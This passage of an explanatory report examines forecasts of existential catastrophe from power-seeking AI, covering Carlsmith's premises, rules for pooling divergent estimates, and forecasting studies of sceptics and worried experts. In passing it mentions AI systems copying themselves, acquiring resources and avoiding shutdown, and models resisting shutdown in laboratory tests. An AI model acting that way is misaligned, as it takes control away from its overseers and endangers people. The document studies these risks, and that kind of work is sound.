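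The total depends partly on how fast AI advances, so someone who becomes certain of the first premise and changes nothing else should raise the 5.1% to 7.9%. It also depends on the deadline. The superforecasters gave 6% for an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2070.

They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the rest. Their medians for the first three multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their medians for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They differed from him most on the fifth premise, apparently because they expected people to regain control even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Carlsmith remarked about their answers that the sixth premise, whether a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, is largely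 a question of ethics, so it isn't really a forecast.

Open Philanthropy also published twelve reviews by other researchers. One reviewer, Eli Lifland, estimated 30%. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, shortened the argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. He thought the resulting 77% was a bit too low. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he corrected to about 4% in the Alignment Newsletter. When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters for an overall probability, their median was 1%. In terms of odds, Soares's 77% is more than 300 times as high as the superforecasters' 1%.

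### The multiple-stage objection

Soares and Lifland both think that dividing the argument into stages makes people's estimates too low. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* raises the same objection against a blogger who multiplied five stages and reached an optimistic conclusion. Even if each stage has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five do is only 59%, and at 80% each it is about one in three. According to that essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy".

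If the conditional probabilities are right, their product is exactly the probability that every stage happens. The objection to multiplying them is that people tend to get the numbers wrong in the same direction.

One reason is that they don't fully imagine the earlier stages having come true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three stages has a 90% chance of going wrong, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before anything has happened, every stage has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But the first stage going wrong would be strong evidence that AI is hard to control. The second stage would then have an 82% chance of going wrong, and if that also went wrong, the third would have an 89% chance, so the correct product is 36.5%.

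People may also avoid giving very high probabilities because these sound overconfident. If so, every extra stage lowers the overall probability, even if that stage is almost certain. A catastrophe might also skip a stage. Soares gives the example of dangerous systems that somebody deploys by accident, even though nobody found them attractive to deploy.

Lifland objects that the stages encourage readers to picture one or a few dangerous systems, when what matters is whether every developer in the world will avoid deploying one. If ten developers each had an independent 20% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 89%. Lifland would prefer to start by asking how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

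Carlsmith replied that this would be too broad, because the report would then have to cover misuse, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world can reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems. Starting from safety can also create the opposite bias. If safety requires six things to go right, and a cautious person gives each an 80% chance, then safety is only 26% likely and disaster looks 74% likely.

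In the report itself, Carlsmith had accepted that the biases behind the multiple-stage objection might affect his numbers, but pointed out that a single overall guess can hide how many separate things have to happen. He repeated the point in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He also restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%. The match is weak evidence against a bias, because he was trying to keep the two versions consistent.

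Evidence about the size of the bias is limited. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% was five times the product of their medians. Some of that gap may be an artefact, since the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. In a 2022 survey of 42 people who follow debates about AI risk, respondents' overall estimates roughly matched the products of their answers to the separate questions.

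So splitting the argument into stages may lower some people's estimates by a factor of a few, but this effect can't explain most of the difference between Soares and the superforecasters. Soares put the probability that misaligned systems, once deployed, would cause an existential catastrophe at 95%. The superforecasters' last three medians imply a probability of 0.5% for much the same claim.

### Three pooling rules

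A grant-maker who has estimates from 1% to 77% may still need a single number. The simplest pooling rule is the linear pool, the weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights add up to one. The geometric pool is the weighted geometric mean of the odds. If o₁ stands for the first person's odds, o₂ for the second's and so on, the pooled odds are

o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

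A third rule multiplies the odds. It treats each person's number as the result of updating a shared prior on separate evidence. If the prior odds were o₀, the first person's evidence must have had a likelihood ratio of o₁/o₀, so someone who had everybody's evidence would have odds of

o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) × … × (oₙ/o₀)

Suppose three people put the odds of a catastrophe at 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000, which are probabilities of about 9%, 1% and 0.1%. With equal weights, the rules give very different answers:

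| Rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 3.4% |
| Geometric pool | 1.0% |
| Multiplying odds, shared prior of 1 to 1 | 0.0001% |
| Multiplying odds, shared prior of 1 to 10 | 0.01% |
| Multiplying odds, shared prior of 1 to 1,000 | 50% |

The last row reaches even odds although none of the three people is above 10%. If they all started at 1 to 1,000, the first must have found evidence worth 100 to 1 and the second evidence worth 10 to 1, while the third found nothing either way. If these pieces of evidence are independent, together they are worth 1,000 to 1, which raises the starting odds of 1 to 1,000 to even odds.

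The linear pool depends mostly on the highest estimate. If the third person's odds fell from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to a million, the linear pool would stay at 3.4%, but the geometric pool would fall from 1% to 0.1%. If even one person answers zero, the geometric pool is zero, whatever the others answer.

Mathematicians have worked out which properties uniquely identify each pooling rule. Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) and Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016) are the standard guides to these theorems. Tammet, Järv and Draheim's *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) summarises the result for the linear pool, which under certain conditions is the only rule that keeps any probability everyone agrees on and makes the pooled probability of a claim depend only on the probabilities people give to that claim.

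The geometric pool lacks the second of these properties when there are more than two possible outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, defines it by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each possible state of the world, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. With only two states, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Now suppose two forecasters both give a catastrophe 10%. One gives 80% to "safe because AI is easy to control" and 10% to "safe because governments step in", and the other gives the reverse. The pooled probability of a catastrophe is

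0.1 / (0.1 + 2 × √(0.8 × 0.1)) = 15%

The forecasters agree on 10%, yet the pool rises to 15% because somebody asked them why the world would be safe.

Pettigrew mainly discusses groups whose members answer different questions, as Soares and the superforecasters did. In one example, the first person gives 10%, 40% and 50% to three possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. The second gives 20% and 60% to the first two and doesn't mention the third. Averaging the available answers gives 15%, 50% and 50%, which add up to 115%. But the second person's answers imply 20% for the third possibility, and filling that in before averaging gives 15%, 50% and 35%, which add up to 100%.

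When estimates are based on different versions of Carlsmith's argument, it is therefore safer to pool the overall probabilities than the probabilities of the separate premises. If Carlsmith's original 5%, Shah's 4%, Lifland's 30%, Soares's 77% and the superforecasters' 1% get equal weight, the linear pool is 23% and the geometric pool is 11%. If the superforecasters instead count as 21 people who each said 1%, the pools fall to 5.5% and 1.6%. The choice of whose estimates to count matters more here than the choice between the two rules.

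### The dispute over *Dissolving AI Risk*

*Dissolving AI Risk*, written for a 2022 essay competition, used the answers of the 42 survey respondents to argue that the risk was much lower than most of them thought. The survey adapted Carlsmith's premises but set no deadline and assumed that advanced AI would be invented. The essay used a computer to generate 5,000 artificial opinions, each made by picking a respondent at random for each question and multiplying their answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to study why humans have seen no sign of aliens.

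In about half of the artificial opinions the risk was below 3%, and in 7.6% it was above 35%. Their geometric pool was 1.6%, which the author presented as the best estimate. The author's explanation was that low answers affect a product more than high ones do. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth answer can't raise the product because no probability is higher than 100%.

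A critic replied that the essay's own results ruled out 1.6%. If there is a 7.6% chance that the world is one where the risk is above 35%, that possibility alone contributes at least

0.076 × 0.35 = 2.66%

to the total, even if the risk is zero in every other case.

The author answered that the spread of possible risks matters more than any single number. He compared the problem to buying a house in a district where a bad electrician wired some of the houses. Those houses each have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. If the average risk is 10%, no house actually has that risk. A sensible buyer would find out who did the wiring, replace it if it was the bad electrician's, and otherwise stop worrying.

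This is good advice about what to investigate, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% figure. If the bad electrician wired 18% of the houses, the average risk is about 10%, while the geometric pool is 2.3%. An insurer who based premiums on 2.3% would go bankrupt, because about a tenth of the houses would catch fire every year. A buyer who can't find out who did the wiring should also use 10%. The author conceded a case for the ordinary average of the artificial opinions, about 9.6%.

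Another critic objected to mixing different people's answers. Suppose one person gives 10% to each of six premises and another gives 99% to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we instead create artificial opinions by picking each answer at random from one of the two people, the totals average only 2.6%, because few of these opinions are pessimistic about every premise. Real people are often pessimistic about all six, since a single belief about AI can affect every answer.

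In reply, the author worked out the results without mixing:

| | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing nearly halved the average, but choosing the geometric pool had a much larger effect. Uncertainty about the premises doesn't lower the average, because when a computer draws the answers independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, however widely the answers vary. The essay's main claim, that a proper treatment of uncertainty makes the risk almost ten times lower, therefore depends mostly on the pooling rule.

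The geometric pool may still be a reasonable summary of what 42 people think, but someone who accepts the essay's distribution of possible worlds can't use it as their probability of catastrophe.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

The main theoretical argument for the geometric pool is that it is externally Bayesian. This means that when a group receives new evidence and everyone agrees on its likelihood ratio, the result is the same whether the members update their own probabilities and then pool them, or pool first and then update. Tammet and colleagues credit Christian Genest's 1984 paper with the theorem that connects this property to geometric pools.

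Take the two assessors from the earlier example, whose priors of 20% and 0.1% became 71% and 1% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10:

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Linear pool | 53% | 36% |

The geometric mean of the two assessors' prior odds is 0.0158. Multiplying both assessors' odds by 10 also multiplies the geometric mean by 10, so taking the mean before or after the multiplication gives the same odds of 0.158, or a probability of 13.7%.

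Averaging the priors gives 10.05%, and updating that average on the evidence gives 53%. If each assessor updates first, the average is 36%. A committee that averages its members' probabilities could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on whether it does so before or after they see the evidence.

This looks like a serious fault in the linear pool, but changing the weights removes it. Suppose the committee thinks that one of the two assessors has the right view and doesn't know which. The evidence was more to be expected on the first assessor's view, by a factor of

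(0.2 × 10 + 0.8) / (0.001 × 10 + 0.999) = 2.8

so the committee should now trust the first assessor 2.8 times as much as the second. The weights change from 50% each to 74% and 26%, and the weighted average of 71% and 1% is 53%, the same as when the committee pools first. The figure of 36% comes from keeping the old weights after evidence that favoured one of the assessors.

External Bayesianity also applies only when everybody agrees on the likelihood ratio. People often disagree about that ratio for evidence about AI catastrophe, so the property is a weaker reason to prefer the geometric pool than it first appears.

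### Which rule fits which situation

Tammet and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on what the numbers mean and how their sources are related. They constructed cases where they could calculate the correct probability, then checked which rule produced it.

| What the two numbers are | Rule that gives the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Probabilities under two alternatives, only one of which holds | Linear pool, weighted by the probability of each alternative |
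| Results of updating a shared prior on independent evidence | Multiplying the odds, with the prior counted once |
| Two reports of the same evidence | Geometric pool |
| Reports on independent evidence from an even prior, when both sources double the log-odds that their evidence justifies | Geometric pool |

For example, a question about "Cambridge" could be about the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the correct probability is the average, 55%. But if one model examines an image and another examines a separate text, and both start from even odds and arrive at 80%, each has found evidence favoring yes by 4 to 1. The combined odds are then 16 to 1, or 94%, whereas averaging would give 80%.

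The researchers used a betting game to measure how much a player loses by using the wrong rule. The player divides all their money between "yes" and "no" according to the pooled probability. When the evidence was independent, the money of a player who averaged grew about a fifth more slowly than it could have. When only one of two alternatives held, a player who multiplied the odds lost money slowly, although averaging would have made a profit.

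An accuracy test that only checks which side of 50% a forecast is on can miss these differences, because for any two reports the linear pool, the geometric pool and the product of the odds (with an even prior) are always on the same side. Decisions about catastrophes usually depend on whether the probability is above a much lower threshold. If a precaution costs 2% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 2%. For the three people with odds of 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000, the precaution is worth taking under the linear pool (3.4%) but not under the geometric pool (1.0%).

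No formula that uses only the reported numbers can be right every time. Suppose a dealer gives three players one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and whoever has the king wins. The first two players look only at their own cards, and each says that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Neither of them can have the king, so the third player is certain to win, but all the usual ways of averaging their estimates would give 50%.

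Estimates of AI catastrophe don't fit any row of the table exactly. The people who put numbers into Carlsmith's argument shared much of their evidence, so multiplying their odds would count the same arguments repeatedly, but they also had some evidence of their own. Tammet and colleagues simulated sources that shared half of their evidence and found no single weighting of the log-odds that fully corrected for the overlap. They also assumed throughout that the analyst knows how the reports arose, and nobody knows this for AI forecasters.

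When forecasters disagree most widely, the linear pool seems the best of these rules. Soares and the superforecasters appear to have different theories of how AI will develop, and at most one can be roughly right. An organisation that thinks each theory is equally likely to be right should use the linear pool, which is the average of 77% and 1%, or 39%, instead of the geometric pool of 16%. Equal weights are a strong assumption, though. If the organisation gives Soares's theory only a 10% chance, the weighted average falls to 8.6%.

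Even then, it is better for the organisation to work out the consequences of each expert's number separately and average the results than to average the numbers first. Suppose two experts put an institution's risk of collapse at 10% and 0.1% a year. The average risk is about 5% a year, which implies an expected lifetime of about 20 years. But if one of the experts is right, the expected lifetime is either 10 years or 1,000, and the average of those is 505.

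### Extremizing

If five people each have a different piece of evidence and all say 70%, somebody with all five pieces would probably be more confident than 70%. Extremizing is meant to correct for this by moving the pooled probability further from 50%. The usual method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 2.5, for instance, 70% becomes 89%.

The right power depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Tammet and colleagues show that squaring the geometric pool's odds gives the correct answer for two well-calibrated forecasters with an even prior and independent evidence. If both have the same evidence, the correct power is one, which means no extremizing.

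Extremizing has done well in forecasting tournaments. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested it on answers from 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions, and it had the lowest squared error of the methods they compared. Even without extremizing, the geometric pool did better than the average or the median.

Results from the forecasting website Metaculus were less favourable to extremizing. On 847 resolved questions, extremizing with a power of 2.5 gave almost the same squared error as the ordinary geometric pool (0.115 against 0.116). Its logarithmic score was worse (0.386 against 0.370, where lower is better), probably because it made some wrong forecasts more confident. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores more than switching from the linear to the geometric pool did.

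There are strong reasons to doubt that the tournament record applies to rare catastrophes. Raising odds of 1 to 100 to the power of 2.5 gives 1 to 100,000. This moves the estimate away from 50%, but new evidence should move people away from their prior, which for a rare event may be far below 50%. If the three people in the earlier example started from odds of 1 to 1,000 and found independent evidence, the correct pooled probability is 50%. Extremizing their geometric pool lowers the estimate to one in 100,000 when it should rise.

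Forecasters can choose a suitable power for geopolitical questions by checking which one would have worked best on past questions. There are no past AI catastrophes to check against, and a mistake would hardly change ordinary tournament scores. If an event has a 1% chance, forecasting one in 100,000 adds only about 0.0001 to the expected squared error, too little to show up in scores given to three decimal places. The mistake could still cause large losses, because an organisation that believed the lower figure would reject a precaution costing a thousandth of the loss it prevents. At a probability of 1%, that precaution is worth ten times its cost.

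## Why argument did not close the gap: two studies of sceptics and worried experts

Pooling rules combine people's estimates without changing anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute twice tried to narrow forecasters' disagreements through argument instead. In 2022 it offered 169 people money to persuade one another about catastrophic risks, and in 2023 it brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI for eight weeks. In both studies, the typical participant's views changed little.

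### The Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments and revised their forecasts.

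The organisers couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, because nobody will know the outcome in time. They used reciprocal scoring instead, according to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' answers best earned more. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

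The tournament asked about two outcomes that are easy to confuse. Extinction meant that AI reduces the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered, and these were their medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
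| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

For extinction, the experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but eight times for 2100. The 2030 numbers are the least reliable, because hardly anyone has practice distinguishing one in a million from one in ten thousand. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) pointed to a separate survey of the public, in which the median probability of extinction fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but had no test to support this.

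Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

The experts were not a random sample of AI researchers. About 42% of all experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long funded work on AI risk. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

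Those in the top fifth at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100, with 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, though only five experts were in this group. This would favour the sceptics if predicting opinions takes the same skill as predicting events. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

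### Eight weeks of argument

After the tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. The institute designed its second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), partly to test this. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried participants, whom they chose mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

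The sceptics questioned AI risk specialists and read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, both groups could describe each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their remaining disagreement.

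| Probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Accounts of the study that give 25% and 0.1% therefore use the starting medians. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points. In odds, the ratio of the worried group's median to the sceptics' fell from 333 to 208, a reduction of only 8% on a logarithmic scale.

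Argument may not explain even that change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. (GPT-4 had come out just before the study began.) Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive. The study counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, as existential catastrophe, so this person's estimate fell even though they may not have become more optimistic.

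To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 208, such as an observation that is almost certain if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and has less than a 0.5% chance otherwise. Nobody produced such evidence in eight weeks, which is unsurprising because both groups already knew most of the public evidence.

Such results aren't unusual for this kind of project. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

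### Looking for a question that would settle it

The institute also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates for 2100. They came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for quick forecasts and then studied the most promising in more depth. For each question, participants estimated how likely a yes was and how likely they would consider catastrophe to be after a yes.

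One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The 5% is less discouraging than it sounds, because people who update by Bayes' rule can't expect to move in a particular direction. The average of their possible posteriors, weighted by how likely they think each is, equals their present probability. Each side therefore expects any narrowing of the gap to come from the other side.

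Suppose a worried person at 20% would go to 25% if a dangerous capability appeared by 2030 and to 15% if it didn't, and thinks both equally likely. A sceptic at 0.12% would go to 0.75% or 0.05%, and gives the capability a 10% chance. The sceptic expects the worried person to end up at

0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 15% = 16%

and the worried person expects the sceptic to end up at 0.4%. If the two agreed on how likely the capability was to appear, neither would expect the gap to narrow at all.

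Learning the answer to a question can be expected to close the gap only if the two sides disagree about that answer, and on near-term matters they often don't. The tournament had found surprisingly close agreement on 45 shorter-run questions between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Measuring the gap in percentage points also understates how much sceptics change their minds. A sceptic who went from 0.12% to 1% would have multiplied their odds by more than eight but closed the gap by less than one percentage point.

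The most informative questions for the worried group were about whether researchers would learn to align AI with human intentions, while those for the sceptics were about new lethal technologies and actual cases of AI seeking power. Many sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would update on a real demonstration. Economic effects and most measures of AI capability, which dominate public debate, did little to change either group's views.

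### Agreement over a thousand years

The disagreement was much smaller when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction through AI, a halving of the human population because of misaligned AI, and very low human well-being because of AI. The median probability that at least one would happen was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the worried group.

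Both groups also expected AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains to arrive by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. They differed on what would happen afterwards. The median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

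Some of this agreement probably comes from the broader definition. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than 20 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. Part of that difference must be harm short of extinction or permanent collapse, and part must be harm they expect later. But the definition can't account for all of the agreement, because the medians were still 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the worried experts on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100.

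People who are sceptical about the risk this century may thus not be optimistic about AI, and several sceptics objected to the label. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In the tournament, too, when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. For someone allocating such money, the gap between the two groups' probabilities matters less than its size suggests.

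### What Bayesian theory predicts

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior for a claim if their posteriors are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have seen entirely different evidence and never share it.

The proof is short. Let E be everything that is common knowledge between them, and divide E into the cases that the first person's evidence can tell apart. That person's probability for the claim must be the same number, p, in every case, because otherwise p wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaging over the cases gives

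P(claim | E) = p

The same reasoning for the second person, whose posterior is q, gives P(claim | E) = q. Both equations use the same prior P, so p equals q. If the two people had different priors, the equations would use two different functions, and p and q could differ forever.

When the theorem's conditions hold, agreement can come quickly. If both groups had started at odds of 1 to 50 and then saw independent evidence, estimates of 20% and 0.12% would imply likelihood ratios of 12.5 and 0.06. Multiplying the shared prior odds by both ratios gives a probability of 1.5%. Each group could work this out from the other's estimate without hearing any arguments.

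Participants saw one another's forecasts, so the theorem's condition that forecasts be common knowledge was roughly met. The theorem also requires common knowledge that everyone is rational and honest, which is harder to achieve. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors the most doubtful. That assumption looks doubtful here too, because the sceptics started from the fact that most change is slow, while the worried group started from the fate of less intelligent species.

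Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation for the tournament result: participants weren't reasoning like Bayesians at all. When questions were about the more distant future, and a mistake was less likely to embarrass them, people may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. In support of this, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

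The first finding doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because people with different priors about AI's long-term effects would also agree about next year and disagree about 2100. The second fits biased reasoning better, though it might only mean that worried people mostly know other worried people.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that shared evidence can make people's forecasts converge even when their priors differ. Their theorem concerns two people who watch the same endless series of observations and agree about which outcomes have zero probability. Both should be certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for future events will shrink towards zero as observations accumulate.

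Nobody in either group gave existential catastrophe a probability of zero, so a refusal to consider it isn't what prevents agreement. But the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement can take. Spreading a 20% risk evenly from 2023 to 2100 gives a rate of about 0.29% a year. Ten years without a catastrophe are only 1.03 times as probable if the rate is zero as if it is 0.29%, so such a decade would hardly bring the two sides closer.

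Warning signs could close the gap faster, but only if both sides interpret them in the same way. Suppose models resist shutdown in ten laboratory tests in a row. A worried person might think each result is twice as probable when a catastrophe is coming as when one is not, and so multiply their odds of catastrophe by 1,024. A sceptic who considers the tests artificial would leave their odds unchanged, and the gap would grow. The two could agree closely on how often models resist shutdown in such tests and still disagree about the catastrophe until 2100, when the outcome would be known.

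### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have asked how much people should change their beliefs when someone equally well informed and capable disagrees with them. David Christensen's best-known example is about two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one calculates that each person owes $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now be about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own.

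Adam Elga defends a similar "conciliatory" view. If you thought beforehand that a friend was as likely as you to be right when the two of you disagreed, the disagreement alone can't show that you are the better judge. Otherwise, you could conclude that you were more reliable just by noticing how often your friend's answers differed from yours.

Thomas Kelly takes a more "steadfast" position. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, and one person says 20% while the other misreads it and says 80%. Splitting the difference would move both to 50%, as if the evidence no longer counted. Kelly holds that the person who judged it correctly may have to move, but less than the person who made the mistake. Conciliators reply that this is of little use as advice, because the mistaken person also feels that they judged the evidence correctly.

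The 2023 participants were steadfast. The average of their final medians is about 10% and the geometric pool is 1.7%, and the sceptics stayed far below both. Whether this was unreasonable depends on whether they should have regarded one another as equally reliable. Elga concedes that in disputes over abortion, for example, people disagree about so many connected questions that each side has grounds, given its own views, to think the other less reliable.

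AI risk looks like such a case. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Each side could also find reasons to discount the other. Some sceptics admitted that technical questions were outside their expertise, and the organisers had chosen the worried group partly because they expected its members to be worried.

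Participants did defer to people they already trusted. In both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind among people whose reasoning participants respected would signal important new evidence. This is sensible, but the groups may keep disagreeing for a long time if each waits for its own members to change their minds first.

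Someone outside both groups can't simply stick to their own estimate, because they haven't formed a considered one. They might instead ask which group has predicted AI better so far.

### Whether track records can decide

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI:

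| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Dividing the probability the experts gave each result by the probability the superforecasters gave it yields a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same advances in language models drove all four results, so the true figure may be closer to 3 to 1.

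Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that current trends would continue. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk.

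More recent evidence confirms that most people underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had expected faster progress than most people. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, which many readers dismissed as industry hype. But his projections of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued still turned out to be too low.

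Some worried forecasters erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, then revised the figure to about 75% in July. At that pace, something they expected to take 12 months would take 16.

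It is tempting to infer that people who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the danger. For the 2023 sceptics, the most direct version of this inference fails. They already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so becoming certain of it would raise their 0.12% only to

0.12% / 0.9 = 0.13%

If advanced AI arrives earlier, there is more time for things to go wrong before 2100. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption. The experts' median went from 2% to 6%. The two groups' odds differed by a factor of nine without the assumption and six with it, so agreeing on the date would remove only about a sixth of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

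A sceptic might also treat the surprises as a reason to trust their own judgement less. Suppose a sceptic estimates the risk at 0.12% but gives a 5% chance that the worried group is right and the risk is 20%. Their overall probability is 1.1%. If the record favours the worried view by 3 to 1, that 5% becomes 14% and the overall probability rises to 2.8%. At 65 to 1, the overall probability would rise to 15.5%.

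This calculation assumes that worried people predicted faster progress than sceptics. The experts as a group did predict faster progress, but the most and least concerned participants largely agreed about the near future. People can also expect rapid progress and little danger, as many in the industry do. The record therefore supports the experts' forecasts of faster progress much more strongly than it supports a high estimate of risk.

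Faster progress does cast doubt on the sceptics' date of 2450. They thought severe harm from AI fairly likely over a thousand years, and their low estimate for this century depended partly on humans staying in charge for several more centuries. A sceptic who now expects AI to displace humans before 2100 can't keep the 0.12% estimate without another reason to think the transition would be safe. The superforecasters' answer of 1% suggests that many of them had such reasons in 2022, but they gave that answer three years before the olympiad result, to which they had assigned a 2.3% chance.

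## Forecasts by expert panels and language models in 2026

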